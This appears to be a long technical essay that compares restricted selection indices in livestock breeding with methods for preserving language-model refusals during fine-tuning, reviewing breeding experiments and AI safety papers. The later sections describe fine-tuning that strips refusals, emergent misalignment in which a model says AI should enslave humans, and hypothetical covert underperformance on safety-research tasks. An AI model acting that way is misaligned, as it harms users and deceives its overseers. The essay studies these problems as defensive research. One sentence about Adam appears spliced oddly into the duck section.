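Eisen's laboratory in North Carolina tried to change the fatness of mice without changing their body weight. The researchers measured fatness by the weight of the epididymal fat pad, a deposit near the testes. They selected two replicate lines for more fat and two for less over eight generations, choosing parents within families. The high-fat lines responded as expected. In the low-fat lines, the fat pad did not shrink and the mice grew heavier.

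Choosing only within families makes selection weak, because even the best family can contribute only a few parents. Eisen et al. (1995), in *Long-term restricted index selection in mice designed to change fat-content*, tested whether this had caused the failure. They crossed the replicate lines, let the mice mate at random for two generations, and then applied the same restricted index with stronger selection, choosing the best individuals regardless of family. The high-fat lines again responded as the theory predicts. In the low-fat lines, fat decreased only slightly and body weight rose again.

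That rules out weak selection as the explanation. A fixed error in the estimated covariance also fits poorly, because an error that raised body weight in the low-fat lines should have lowered it in the high-fat lines. Eisen et al. suggest that selection changed the gene frequencies and therefore the covariances, and that a restricted index may be especially sensitive to such changes. They could not rule out drift or linkage disequilibrium, in which variants of different genes occur together more often than chance would predict. The second failure makes it less likely that drift is the whole explanation, but the new lines descended from the old ones, so they weren't fully independent.

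*Multitrait restricted and desired gains selection indices designed to change growth* (Eisen, 1993) reports a separate experiment that compared a restricted index with a desired-gains index, with randomly selected lines as controls. The restricted index was meant to increase body weight and hind carcass weight without changing the fat pad. The desired-gains index was meant to increase both weights and reduce two fat deposits in set proportions.

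The index scores responded well to selection. Their realised heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring, was 0.65 with the restricted index and 0.50 with the desired-gains index, compared with estimates of 0.32 and 0.37 before selection. The uncertainties are large enough that these differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a shortfall. However, the individual traits didn't closely follow their predictions. Eisen lists drift, weak selection, wrong estimates and changing genetic parameters as possible reasons.

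An index can respond as predicted even when its component traits do not, because errors in different traits can cancel out in the total. The prediction for a restricted trait is more sensitive to error. In the pig example, the predicted change is 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, so a modest error in either product means the trait will change. A breeder who checks only the average index score would not notice that change.

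### Turkeys, hens and ducks

Abplanalp, Ogasawara and Asmundson (1963) selected turkeys for seven generations to be heavier at 8 weeks without being heavier at 24 weeks. They held 24-week weight constant, and 8-week weight rose steadily but considerably less than predicted. Their index assumed a genetic correlation of 0.8 between the two weights. They reported realised values of 0.5 and 1.0, but McCarthy recalculated them and found consistent values of 0.6.

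Garwood, Lowe and Bohren (1978), in *A replicated single generation test of a restricted selections index in poultry*, got results closer to their predictions. They selected chickens for total egg mass up to 40 weeks of age, using the number of days each hen had been laying, the rate of lay and egg weight. The index allowed no increase in the number of laying days (on a logarithmic scale). After one generation, the average changes in the index and its components across the replicates were close to those predicted, and the restricted trait did not change. All the improvement in egg mass came from heavier eggs.

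The longest record here from an actual breeding programme comes from Brown Tsaiya ducks in Taiwan, whose breeders wanted more eggs without heavier eggs or heavier ducks. Cheng, Poivey and colleagues describe the programme in *Prediction of genetic gains in body weight, egg production and shell quality*. The breeders first kept the half of the females that scored highest on a restricted index, and from these kept the half with the strongest eggshells. They chose males in a similar way, using the records of four sisters. The table shows the estimated genetic changes per generation over five generations.

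| Trait | Aim | Change per generation | Share of genetic standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eggs laid up to 52 weeks | Raise | +0.94 | 9.4% |
| Egg weight | Hold | +0.18 g | 6.1% |
| Body weight | Hold | +8.0 g | 8.6% |
| Shell strength at 30 weeks | Raise | +0.017 kg/cm² | 9.3% |
| Shell strength at 40 weeks | Raise | +0.014 kg/cm² | 6.3% |

Relative to its genetic variation, body weight rose almost as fast as egg number, although the index was meant to keep it constant. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the shell test. Ducks that lay eggs with stronger shells tend to have genes for heavier eggs (the genetic correlation is about 0.5), and the shell test raised body weight as well. Even if the index had been exactly right, the traits would still have changed, because the breeders did not select on the index alone. Projecting a gradient and then letting Adam rescale it is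 a similar mistake.

The effect on egg weight was predictable. The calculation for males, which includes both stages of selection, gives an expected rise of 0.5 to 0.6 grams per generation, more than the ducks achieved. As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues propose adding shell strength to the index with a small required gain. They calculate that, with the same selection intensity in females, egg number would then rise 3.5 times as fast while egg weight and body weight stayed constant, or 5.7 times as fast if the index used predicted breeding values instead of the ducks' own measurements.

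The programme had no control line, so all these figures are less certain. The average number of eggs fell from 208.6 in the first generation to 198.8 in the fifth, then rose to 217 in the sixth. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a change in climate caused the fall. They used BLUP to separate genetic from environmental changes, but BLUP depends on the same kind of estimated covariances as the index. An unselected flock would have provided a check that didn't depend on those estimates.

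### How far a wrong correlation moves the fixed trait

In the pig example from the second section, the breeder assumed a genetic correlation of 0.5 between growth and backfat, which gave index weights of 1 and −0.5. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7. The genetic covariance is then 0.28 instead of 0.2, and the standard deviation of the index scores is still 0.975. Per unit of selection intensity, backfat changes by

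(0.28 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.975 = 0.082

phenotypic standard deviations. The table shows this for other true correlations. The last column assumes ten generations with a selection intensity of 1.4 and covariances that do not change on the way.

| True genetic correlation | Growth, per unit of intensity | Backfat, per unit of intensity | Backfat after ten generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.349 | −0.082 | −1.15 |
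| 0.4 | 0.328 | −0.041 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.287 | +0.041 | +0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.267 | +0.082 | +1.15 |

The restriction still helps when the assumed correlation is wrong. If the true value is 0.7, selecting for growth alone would raise backfat by 0.28 per unit of intensity, more than three times as much as with the restriction. But a change of 1.15 standard deviations is large for a trait that was supposed to stay fixed. To keep the change below a quarter of a standard deviation over the ten generations, the breeder would have to know the correlation to within about 0.04. The White Leghorn correlation in the first section was uncertain by 0.19.

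Errors in heritability also matter, though a moderate error does less harm in this example. If the correlation really is 0.5 but the heritability of backfat is 0.3 instead of 0.4, backfat rises by 0.024 per unit of selection intensity.

A general rule for two traits follows if each is measured in genetic standard deviations. Let r be the correlation the breeder assumes and ρ the true one. The index gives the selected trait a weight of 1 and the restricted trait a weight of −r. The weight of 1 moves the selected trait by 1 and the restricted trait by ρ. The weight of −r moves the restricted trait by −r and the selected trait by −rρ. In total,

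change in selected trait ∝ 1 − rρ

change in restricted trait ∝ ρ − r

The table applies this rule to three of the experiments to show how much of their results a wrong correlation could explain. The fourth column compares the selected trait's response with the response the breeders would have predicted from r. The last column gives the change in the restricted trait per unit of change in the selected trait, both in genetic standard deviations.

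| Experiment | Assumed r | Realised ρ | Effect on selected trait | Restricted trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Okada and Hardin's beetles | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4% smaller response | +0.22 |
| Turkeys | 0.8 | 0.6 | 44% larger response | −0.38 |
| Mice weighed at 5 and 10 weeks | 0.75 | 0.91 | 27% smaller response | +0.50 |

The wrong correlation explains very little of the beetles' shortfall in larval weight. For the turkeys, it predicts the opposite of what happened, since the response was smaller than expected and the restricted weight stayed constant. Either wrong heritabilities or changes in the genetic parameters during selection could explain both shortfalls.

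The mouse results fit the rule better, but only in the downward lines, where the restricted weight fell by about 0.6 units for each unit of change in the selected weight, close to the rule's 0.50. In the upward lines the ratios were about 0.3 and −0.3. Something besides the wrong correlation must have made the two directions differ.

### Tests with deliberately wrong estimates

A breeder who gets an unexpected result can rarely tell whether the estimates were wrong from the start. In two experiments on *Tribolium*, researchers avoided this problem by building indices with deliberately wrong numbers.

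Lin, Pevzner and Friars (1979), in *Experimental investigation of errors of heritability estimates in index selection*, selected for the combined gain in larval weight at 13 days and pupal weight at 21 days. They built five indices, which assumed heritabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for larval weight, and used each for three generations in three replicates. Overestimating the heritability reduced the gain more than underestimating it did. Most of the gain came from pupal weight, although it was less heritable than larval weight.

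Overestimates are not necessarily worse than underestimates. Suppose two unrelated traits have the same variance and economic value, and both have a heritability of 0.3. Assuming either 0.9 or 0.1 for one of them loses 11% of the gain, because each is wrong by a factor of three. The range of values tested therefore affects which kind of error looks worse. The indices in the experiment also had no restriction, so it shows only that wrong estimates reduce total gain.

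*Experimental study of the influence of errors of genetic correlation estimates* (1989) is more relevant to restriction. It examined pupal weight at 21 days and adult weight at 31 days, which had a genetic correlation of 0.95 in the starting population. The researchers built three types of index using this value and again using a deliberately wrong one, 0.25, then selected on them for three generations. The unrestricted index was meant to increase both weights, the "optimum" index to change pupal weight by a fixed amount, and the desired-gains index to change pupal and adult weight in the ratio 3 to 1.

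| Index | Difference between lines with the right and wrong correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | Larger gains with the right value, but not significantly |
| Optimum | Similar gains in both weights |
| Desired gains | Similar gains in pupal weight, significantly different gains in adult weight |

The desired-gains index suffered most, and a simplified calculation shows why. If both traits have a genetic variance of 1, the formula b = G⁻¹k gives coefficients proportional to (2.05, −1.85) with the true correlation of 0.95 and (2.75, 0.25) with the wrong one. The correct index needs a large negative coefficient on adult weight to slow its increase, but the wrong index has a small positive one. The wrong index would therefore change the two traits in the ratio 1.04 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

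This error has almost no effect on an unrestricted index of two similar traits. If the traits have the same heritability, variance and economic value, the index gives them equal weights whatever their correlation.

A restriction to zero change should behave more like the desired-gains index, since with two traits the two methods give the same weights when the target for one trait is zero. If a breeder tried to hold adult weight constant and assumed a correlation of 0.25, the rule in the previous section predicts that adult weight would still rise by 0.92 genetic standard deviations for each one gained in pupal weight. The good result for the optimum index is consistent with this, because a required change close to what the traits would do anyway needs little correction.

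### How uncertain the zero is

Breeders estimate genetic covariances from a limited number of families, so the estimates vary from sample to sample. Harris (1964) and later Sales and Hill (1976) showed that an index built from such estimates can't beat the best index, and that its predicted gain is usually too high. The calculation gives extra weight to traits whose heritability happens to be overestimated, and the same chance error inflates the predicted gain.

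For a restricted trait, the prediction gives no hint of the error, because the weights are chosen to make it exactly zero. Let D̂ and b̂ be the estimated covariances and the resulting index weights, with D the true covariances and σ the true standard deviation of the scores. The expected change in the restricted traits is then

i(D − D̂)′b̂ / σ

The estimation errors carry over into the restricted traits, multiplied by the index weights. For the pigs, suppose the standard errors are 0.05 for the genetic covariance and 0.06 for the genetic variance of backfat, and the two errors are unrelated. The predicted change in backfat is then zero, with a standard error of about 0.06 per unit of selection intensity.

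Reducing this uncertainty takes a lot of animals. According to a formula that Alan Robertson published in 1959, if both traits have a heritability h² with a standard error e, the standard error of their genetic correlation is about

(1 − r²)e / (√2 h²)

For the pigs, estimating the correlation with a standard error of 0.04 requires a standard error of about 0.03 in each heritability. A breeder who compares half-siblings needs about 14,000 animals for this, even with families of the best size.

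Crossa, Cerón-Rojas and colleagues (2025) compared indices for rice in *Evaluating the effectiveness of selection indices and their genomic prediction*. They point out that the desired-gains index still lacks a complete theory and, in particular, that the sampling properties of its estimated gain per trait are unknown. An approximate standard error like the one for the pigs can still be calculated, but it treats the index weights as fixed, although they come from the same uncertain estimates. Repeating the whole calculation on simulated data would avoid that assumption.

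Crossa and colleagues also warn that the estimated variance of a desired-gains index can be negative, in which case the expected gains aren't real numbers. This happens only if the estimated phenotypic covariance matrix isn't a valid covariance matrix. They link the problem to the method minimising the variance, but minimising a valid variance can't make it negative.

### Impossible estimates and bending

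Genetic covariance matrices are more prone to this problem, because breeders usually estimate them by subtracting one source of variation from another. This can produce negative estimates of genetic variance or estimated correlations greater than 1. In the mouse experiment, the realised genetic correlations in the upward lines were 0.80 for generations 1 to 5, 0.96 for generations 6 to 10 and 1.19 for generations 11 to 15.

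Several correlations can also be impossible together even if each is possible by itself. Suppose trait A has an estimated genetic correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, while B and C have one of 0.4. If each trait has a genetic variance of 1, the combination B + C − 1.8A has a variance of

1 + 1 + 1.8² + 2 × 0.4 − 4 × 1.8 × 0.9 = −0.44

No real population could have these values, since the correlation between B and C would have to be at least 0.62. An index built from such a matrix can give large weights to combinations of traits that look useful only because of estimation error. Hill and Thompson calculated in 1978 how often estimates are impossible in this way. The risk grows with the number of traits and shrinks with the number of families.

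Hayes and Hill proposed a remedy in 1981, which they called bending. It mixes the estimated genetic matrix Ĝ with a scaled version of the phenotypic matrix P̂, which is usually much better known:

G* = (1 − γ)Ĝ + γλP̂

Here λ is the average eigenvalue of P̂⁻¹Ĝ, and γ sets how far to bend, from 0 (no change) to 1. The eigenvalues are the heritabilities of different combinations of the traits. Bending pulls them all towards their average, which raises the negative ones and lowers those that are probably too high. If the three traits in the example have equal heritabilities and no phenotypic correlations, a γ of 0.081 is just enough to ensure that no combination has a negative variance. The genetic correlations of 0.9 fall to 0.83, and the one of 0.4 falls to 0.37.

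Hayes and Hill developed bending to improve the total gain from an index, but it can cause a restricted trait to change. Suppose the pig breeder's estimates were correct, but the breeder bends them with γ at 0.3. The genetic correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.44, because bending pulls it towards the phenotypic correlation of 0.3. The index then corrects too little for backfat, which rises by 0.024 per unit of intensity. With γ at 1, the genetic matrix becomes proportional to the phenotypic one, so the restricted index is the same as the phenotypic correction from the second section, and backfat rises by 0.084.

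Bending therefore replaces some of the random error in the zero with systematic error. This is worthwhile if the genetic estimates are very poor or if the genetic and phenotypic correlations are similar. A breeder who has good estimates and cares most about the restricted trait should bend the matrix only enough to make it valid.

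## Can the directions that carry safety be identified well enough to protect them?

A projection method can only protect directions that someone has identified. If refusals depend on a few directions in the weights that serve little other purpose, a small reference set could locate them, and protecting them would hardly slow learning. If refusals share their directions with everything else the model does, a developer would have to locate them more accurately, and protecting them would slow learning more. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different versions of the claim that refusals depend on a few directions.

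### The case for a compact subspace

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of aligned Llama 2 models that mattered for refusals but not for general ability. These parts made up about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the components of the weight matrices. Deleting them destroyed much of the models' safety but left general ability mostly intact. Freezing them did not keep the models safe during later fine-tuning.

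Both results can be true at once. In the two-weight model, changing w₁ alone can break safety, but if w₁ is frozen, changing w₂ can still break it.

Later evidence comes from *Safety at One Shot*, which applied singular value decomposition to each layer's safety gradient. The table shows how much of the squared gradient the largest components contain.

| Components | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
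| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A gradient from a few short examples would look concentrated whatever their subject, because each token adds only one direction to it. Agreement between examples is more informative. The main directions from one general refusal overlapped with those from a whole batch by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is stronger evidence if few directions were compared, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces overlap by about 0.005 if the larger has 20 directions, but by 0.5 if it has 2,048.

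In the same experiments, moving the weights along about 20 safety directions restored the original level of safety in models that had lost their refusals. This is good evidence that changes along a few directions can repair refusals, but fine-tuning may still damage them through other directions. In the two-weight model, for example, lowering w₁ can reverse any rise in the sum, even one that w₂ caused.

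*LoX* (2025) defines the safety subspace differently, as the main directions in which alignment changed the weights. It hypothesises that fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting those directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with a low-rank adapter changes a model in directions almost at right angles to the main directions of its original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when the same kind of training adjusted all the weights. The separation may therefore come from the adapter rather than anything special about safety.

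### Testing whether alignment directions are specific to safety

The most direct challenge is *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). They studied five open Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's, as Safe LoRA does. This difference also contains everything else the aligned model learned, so they made a second version for some models by training the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails.

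They split each difference into components and treated the leading directions as a candidate safety subspace. They could then project a later update to keep only the part inside the subspace or only the part outside it.

In the first experiment, they trained the aligned models either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of the update inside the subspace. If the subspace is specific to safety, this should preserve most of the harm and little of the gain in maths. They measured maths by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by having GPT-4o-mini grade answers to the harmful prompts in AdvBench from 1 to 5. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions.

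Alignment directions and random directions kept about the same share of an update's squared length, whether the update was useful or harmful, but the alignment directions had more effect. The table shows the effect of keeping half the directions as a share of the full update's effect, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Maths gain, alignment directions | Maths gain, random | Harm, alignment directions | Harm, random |
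| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions strengthen both useful and harmful learning because they are the directions in which a model's behaviour is most sensitive. They did strengthen both in all five models. But in every model except Llama-3.2 1B, they increased the harm more than they increased the maths gain, so they may be partly specific to safety. The evidence for this is weak, because the full maths gain was as small as 7 points and the published accuracies are rounded to whole points.

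The second experiment was closer to what a defence has to do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness on AdvBench fell together. Removing the leading alignment directions, the supposed safety directions, was worse than removing random ones, because accuracy fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

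The next table shows the same link for Qwen-2.5 3B when they kept only some of the directions in a mixed update.

| Directions kept | GSM8K accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.69 |
| 75% | 68% | 1.76 |
| 99% | 69% | 1.83 |
| Full update | 73% | 1.99 |

Neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal explains these results. In the two models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of XSTest's harmless questions. The pattern also held when they projected one layer at a time and when they used direct preference optimisation to make a model safer.

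They also looked for a safety subspace outside the leading alignment directions, by measuring which updates resemble each other. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions each, then

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁′Q₂) / min(k₁, k₂)

The updates from alignment and harmful training never had the highest overlap of any pair. If there were a shared safety subspace, they should overlap strongly, because alignment makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe. Among the aligned models, the harmful and maths updates overlapped most. Among models trained only on safe answers, the maths update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did.

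The first of these results may only reflect differences in training. The harmful and maths updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas alignment started from the base model and was a much larger process. These differences don't explain the second result as easily.

### Shared activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared activations. They gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: competition maths problems, BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. At each layer, they found the main directions of the activations for each dataset. The directions for the two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems. They take this as evidence against a distinct safety region in the activations.

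However, two sets of prompts can share their main directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first varies evenly between −10 and 10 for all prompts, while the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The first entry accounts for about 97% of the squared length in both sets, so they share the same main direction, but the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly. This fits the *DataShield* result from the first section, in which harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after fine-tuning.

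Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a single activation direction can make a particular model refuse or comply. They dispute the stronger claim that one stable subspace contains safety and nothing else, so that a developer can edit or protect it without affecting other abilities.

### Which methods need a separate subspace

The finding is a problem for methods that treat certain directions as specific to safety. Safe LoRA and LoX both derive these directions from the change that alignment made to the model. *CSULoRA* does too, but it cites the doubt about separability and presents its method as a practical correction without a formal guarantee. SaLoRA has a related problem because it fixes the main output directions for harmful prompts, which harmless prompts may also use.

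Safe LoRA's results vary as one would expect if its subspace also contains things other than safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on harmless tasks and then applied Safe LoRA. The table compares the most accurate version of each method.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, plain adapter | Harmful score, plain adapter | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful score, Safe LoRA |
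| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | GSM8K | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Science questions | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On the maths task, Safe LoRA made both models safer with little or no loss of accuracy, but on the science task it made both less accurate and less safe. A developer who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

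Gradient projection does not need a separate safety subspace. It removes the part of a step that would change the measured safety loss, even if that part would also have helped with the task. Null-space methods hold a layer's outputs on the reference inputs fixed, whether or not other tasks use the same directions. For both kinds of method, shared directions slow learning, but the restriction still holds. WSR-Tune also doesn't assume that alignment directions are specific to safety, because it changes the basis and then freezes the weights with the largest measured effect on refusals.

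A restricted index can hold one trait constant while improving another that shares many of its genes, but if breeders misestimate the genetic covariance, the restricted trait will change. Estimation is also the main difficulty for gradient projection and null-space methods.

### How many reference examples are enough?

A null-space method needs more examples than a gradient method. The gradient method needs one direction at each step, and any typical refusal gives a reasonable estimate of it. The null-space method has to identify the directions that harmful prompts do not use, and a direction can look unused simply because the sample is too small.

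*LSSF* (2026) repairs models after fine-tuning by estimating a low-rank safety subspace. *DNAlign* (2026) uses a null-space projector while making a model safer, and reports how the projector's numerical error depends on the number of samples. The table compares these results with those for SafeGrad (*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*) and GuardSpace (Zhang and colleagues).

| Method | Examples | Result |
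| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGrad | 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 | Harmful scores of 4.6%, 3.5%, 3.7%, 3.9% and 3.9% |
| LSSF | 64 | Best performance, with little change when more are added |
| GuardSpace | 120 | Harmful score of 24.8% |
| GuardSpace | More than 220 | Harmful score of 4% to 6% |
| DNAlign | 500, 1,000, 1,500, 3,000 | Errors of 0.587, 0.042, 1.757 and 2.923 |
| DNAlign | 5,000 to 20,000 | Errors between 0.009 and 0.011 |

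The differences between SafeGrad's scores are small enough to be due to chance, since each score comes from 1,000 test prompts. A hundred examples are evidently enough for SafeGrad on prompts from the same source, but too few for GuardSpace.

A rough count suggests why GuardSpace needs more prompts. If each prompt has ten tokens, 120 prompts give 1,200 input vectors, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs at least 2,896 directions appear unused. With 220 prompts, the minimum falls to 1,896. The projector leaves all of these directions unprotected, even if other harmful prompts use them.

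DNAlign's error is harder to explain, because it was lower with 1,000 samples than with 3,000. A covariance matrix is often hardest to work with numerically when the number of samples is close to the number of dimensions, which is a few thousand in many language models. That might explain the higher error at 3,000. Whatever the cause, a good result at one sample size does not guarantee one at a larger size.

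The choice of threshold raises the same problem. In the example in the fourth section, a threshold of 0.1 left an update of 0.8 along the third direction, which the reference prompts hardly used. If a new kind of harmful prompt had an input of 2 along that direction, the layer's output would change by 1.6. The squared change would be 2.56, more than the total of 2.006 that the unprojected update caused across all the reference prompts.

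For a gradient method, the corresponding choice is how many directions to protect. Protecting the 20 main components of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety gradient leaves 14% of the gradient's squared length unprotected. A step along the unprotected part would change the safety loss 37% as fast (the square root of 0.14) as a step of the same length along the whole gradient. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure is 22%. Protecting more directions shrinks the unprotected part but leaves fewer directions for learning.

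The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. *Safety at One Shot* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate to 95.2%, then tried to repair the model with a single refusal. The table shows how the result depended on the subject of that refusal.

| Subject of the single refusal | Attack success rate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| General security question | 0% |
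| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the worst choice of example removed most of the damage, which supports the idea that refusals share a common direction. But the remaining differences are large for a method said to need only one example. The choice seems to matter less with larger sets, since the source of the 520 prompts used for GuardSpace's projector made little difference.

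A larger set of reference prompts can still miss rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up 1% of harmful requests, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Testing the model on the reference prompts would not reveal the gap, because the projector is built to keep the outputs on those prompts nearly unchanged. A developer could better estimate the effect on missing kinds of request by leaving out one category of harm at a time, building the projector from the others, and measuring how much fine-tuning changes the answers in the omitted category.

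### Behaviour that refusal data leaves out

A restriction protects only the behaviour its reference set measures, which for most of these methods is refusing harmful requests. Refusal rates don't fully track how often a model gives harmful answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used separate judges to detect refusals and harmful content, and found that models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so some answers were safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, these two rates often moved in opposite directions during training.

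Whether a model counted as safer also depended on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a selection of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Other models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions and replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, which the judge often marked as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside any safety score.

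Some kinds of bad behaviour don't involve a harmful request. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice in reply to innocent questions. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Yet it refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them. A reference set of refusals could therefore show little change while the model's wider behaviour became much worse.

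Such behaviour may have its own compact direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and used it to reduce misalignment in models trained on other harmful data. A developer could try to protect such a direction, but would first have to know that the behaviour existed and collect examples of it.

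Covert underperformance, in which a model does worse work than it could and doesn't say so, would be even harder to include. Suppose a model did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on the same tasks described as ordinary work. A refusal set would miss this, because the model would still appear to attempt every task. To detect it, a developer would need pairs of long tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, and a way to grade the work.

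Adding a KL loss on a wide range of ordinary prompts would protect more behaviours than just refusals, but it would also restrict more of what fine-tuning is supposed to change. Even with this loss, the quality of a long piece of work could change a lot when word probabilities change only slightly.

### Comparing a projection with a smaller update

Projection usually makes an update shorter, and a shorter update leaves the model closer to its original, safer state. A fall in the harmful score may therefore come from the shorter update rather than from removing the right directions. A researcher can test this by shrinking the original update to the same length as the projected one, without changing its direction, and comparing the harmful scores of the two resulting models.

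In the two-weight model, projection shortens the update to 32% of its original length. The table compares the projected update with two shrunken updates, one with the same length and one with the same task loss.

| Update | d | Task loss | Safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Unrestricted | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.125 | 0.845 |
| Projected | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.451 | 0.500 |
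| Shrunk to the same length | (0.063, 0.032) | 0.354 | 0.599 |
| Shrunk to the same task loss | (0.02, 0.01) | 0.451 | 0.530 |

Projection appears to reduce the safety loss by 0.345 compared with the unrestricted update. But shortening the update without changing its direction achieves 0.246 of that 0.345, with less harm to the task. At equal task performance, choosing the right direction adds an advantage of only 0.030. Ponkshe and colleagues' random directions provided a similar control for length, since they kept about the same squared length as the alignment directions.

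Matching the length alone may not be enough, because two updates of equal length can differ in how strongly they affect a model's outputs. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026), which is not about safety, tested a method that rescales the components of a trained adapter. Across 18 adapters, the method beat a shrunken update of the same length by 1.44 points on the target task. But the shrunken update's typical effect on each module, which the paper measures as "functional energy", was 2.88 times as large as the rescaled update's. With this effect matched instead of length, the shrunken update scored 0.62 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

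*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a projection similar to Safe LoRA's restored refusals better than matched shrinkage in ordinary cases but no better in others.

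## Does a restriction set at the start still hold at the end?

A breeder calculates index weights from the herd's current genetic covariances, and a developer calculates protected directions from the current model. Selection and training then change the quantities those calculations used. Selection makes some gene variants more common, which alters the covariances. Training changes the model's weights, and each weight's effect on refusals depends on the values of the others.

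### Why selection changes genetic covariances

Suppose a gene has two variants, and each copy of one of them raises a trait by a. If that variant has frequency p, the gene contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the trait's genetic variance. This contribution is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when only one variant remains in the population. If each copy also changes a second trait by c, the gene contributes 2p(1 − p)ac to the genetic covariance between the traits. This contribution is negative when a and c have opposite signs.

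Bohren, Hill and Robertson concluded in 1966 that covariances may be more sensitive than variances to changes in gene frequency. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel in a covariance, so a small change in one of them can change the total by a large proportion. Suppose some genes contribute 0.5 to a covariance and others contribute −0.4, while both groups add to each trait's variance, for a total of 0.9. If selection reduces the first contribution to 0.4, the variance falls by 11%, but the covariance falls from 0.1 to zero.

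Selection also changes variances and covariances without changing gene frequencies, because the chosen parents are more alike than the whole herd. This effect should weaken a correct restriction very little. If the traits are normally distributed and the index scores are unrelated to the breeding values for backfat, choosing high scorers does not change the variance of those breeding values or their covariances with other traits. Changes in gene frequencies are therefore the greater threat to the restriction.

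### A restriction that lasts only for simple traits

Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, applied the 1966 theory to restricted indices. Their computer model has two traits, X and Y, and four genes:

- A affects only X.
- B changes both traits in the same direction.
- C changes the traits in opposite directions.
- D affects only Y.

The index is the measured value of the unrestricted trait minus b times the measured value of the restricted trait, where b is the genetic covariance between the two traits divided by the restricted trait's genetic variance. Mortimer and James calculated b in the starting population and used the same value for ten generations, selecting the top or bottom 40%, 20% or 5%. The restriction can last only if the ratio of that covariance to that variance stays the same.

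They tried seven sets of gene effects, each with seven sets of starting frequencies. The restriction held for only one set of gene effects, in which only B and D were active and each copy had an effect of 1. With those effects, X stayed constant from every set of starting frequencies. Only B affects X, and each copy of B adds 1 to both X and Y, so the covariance of X and Y always equals the variance of X, and b is always 1. B therefore cancels out of the index Y − X, and selection acts only on D.

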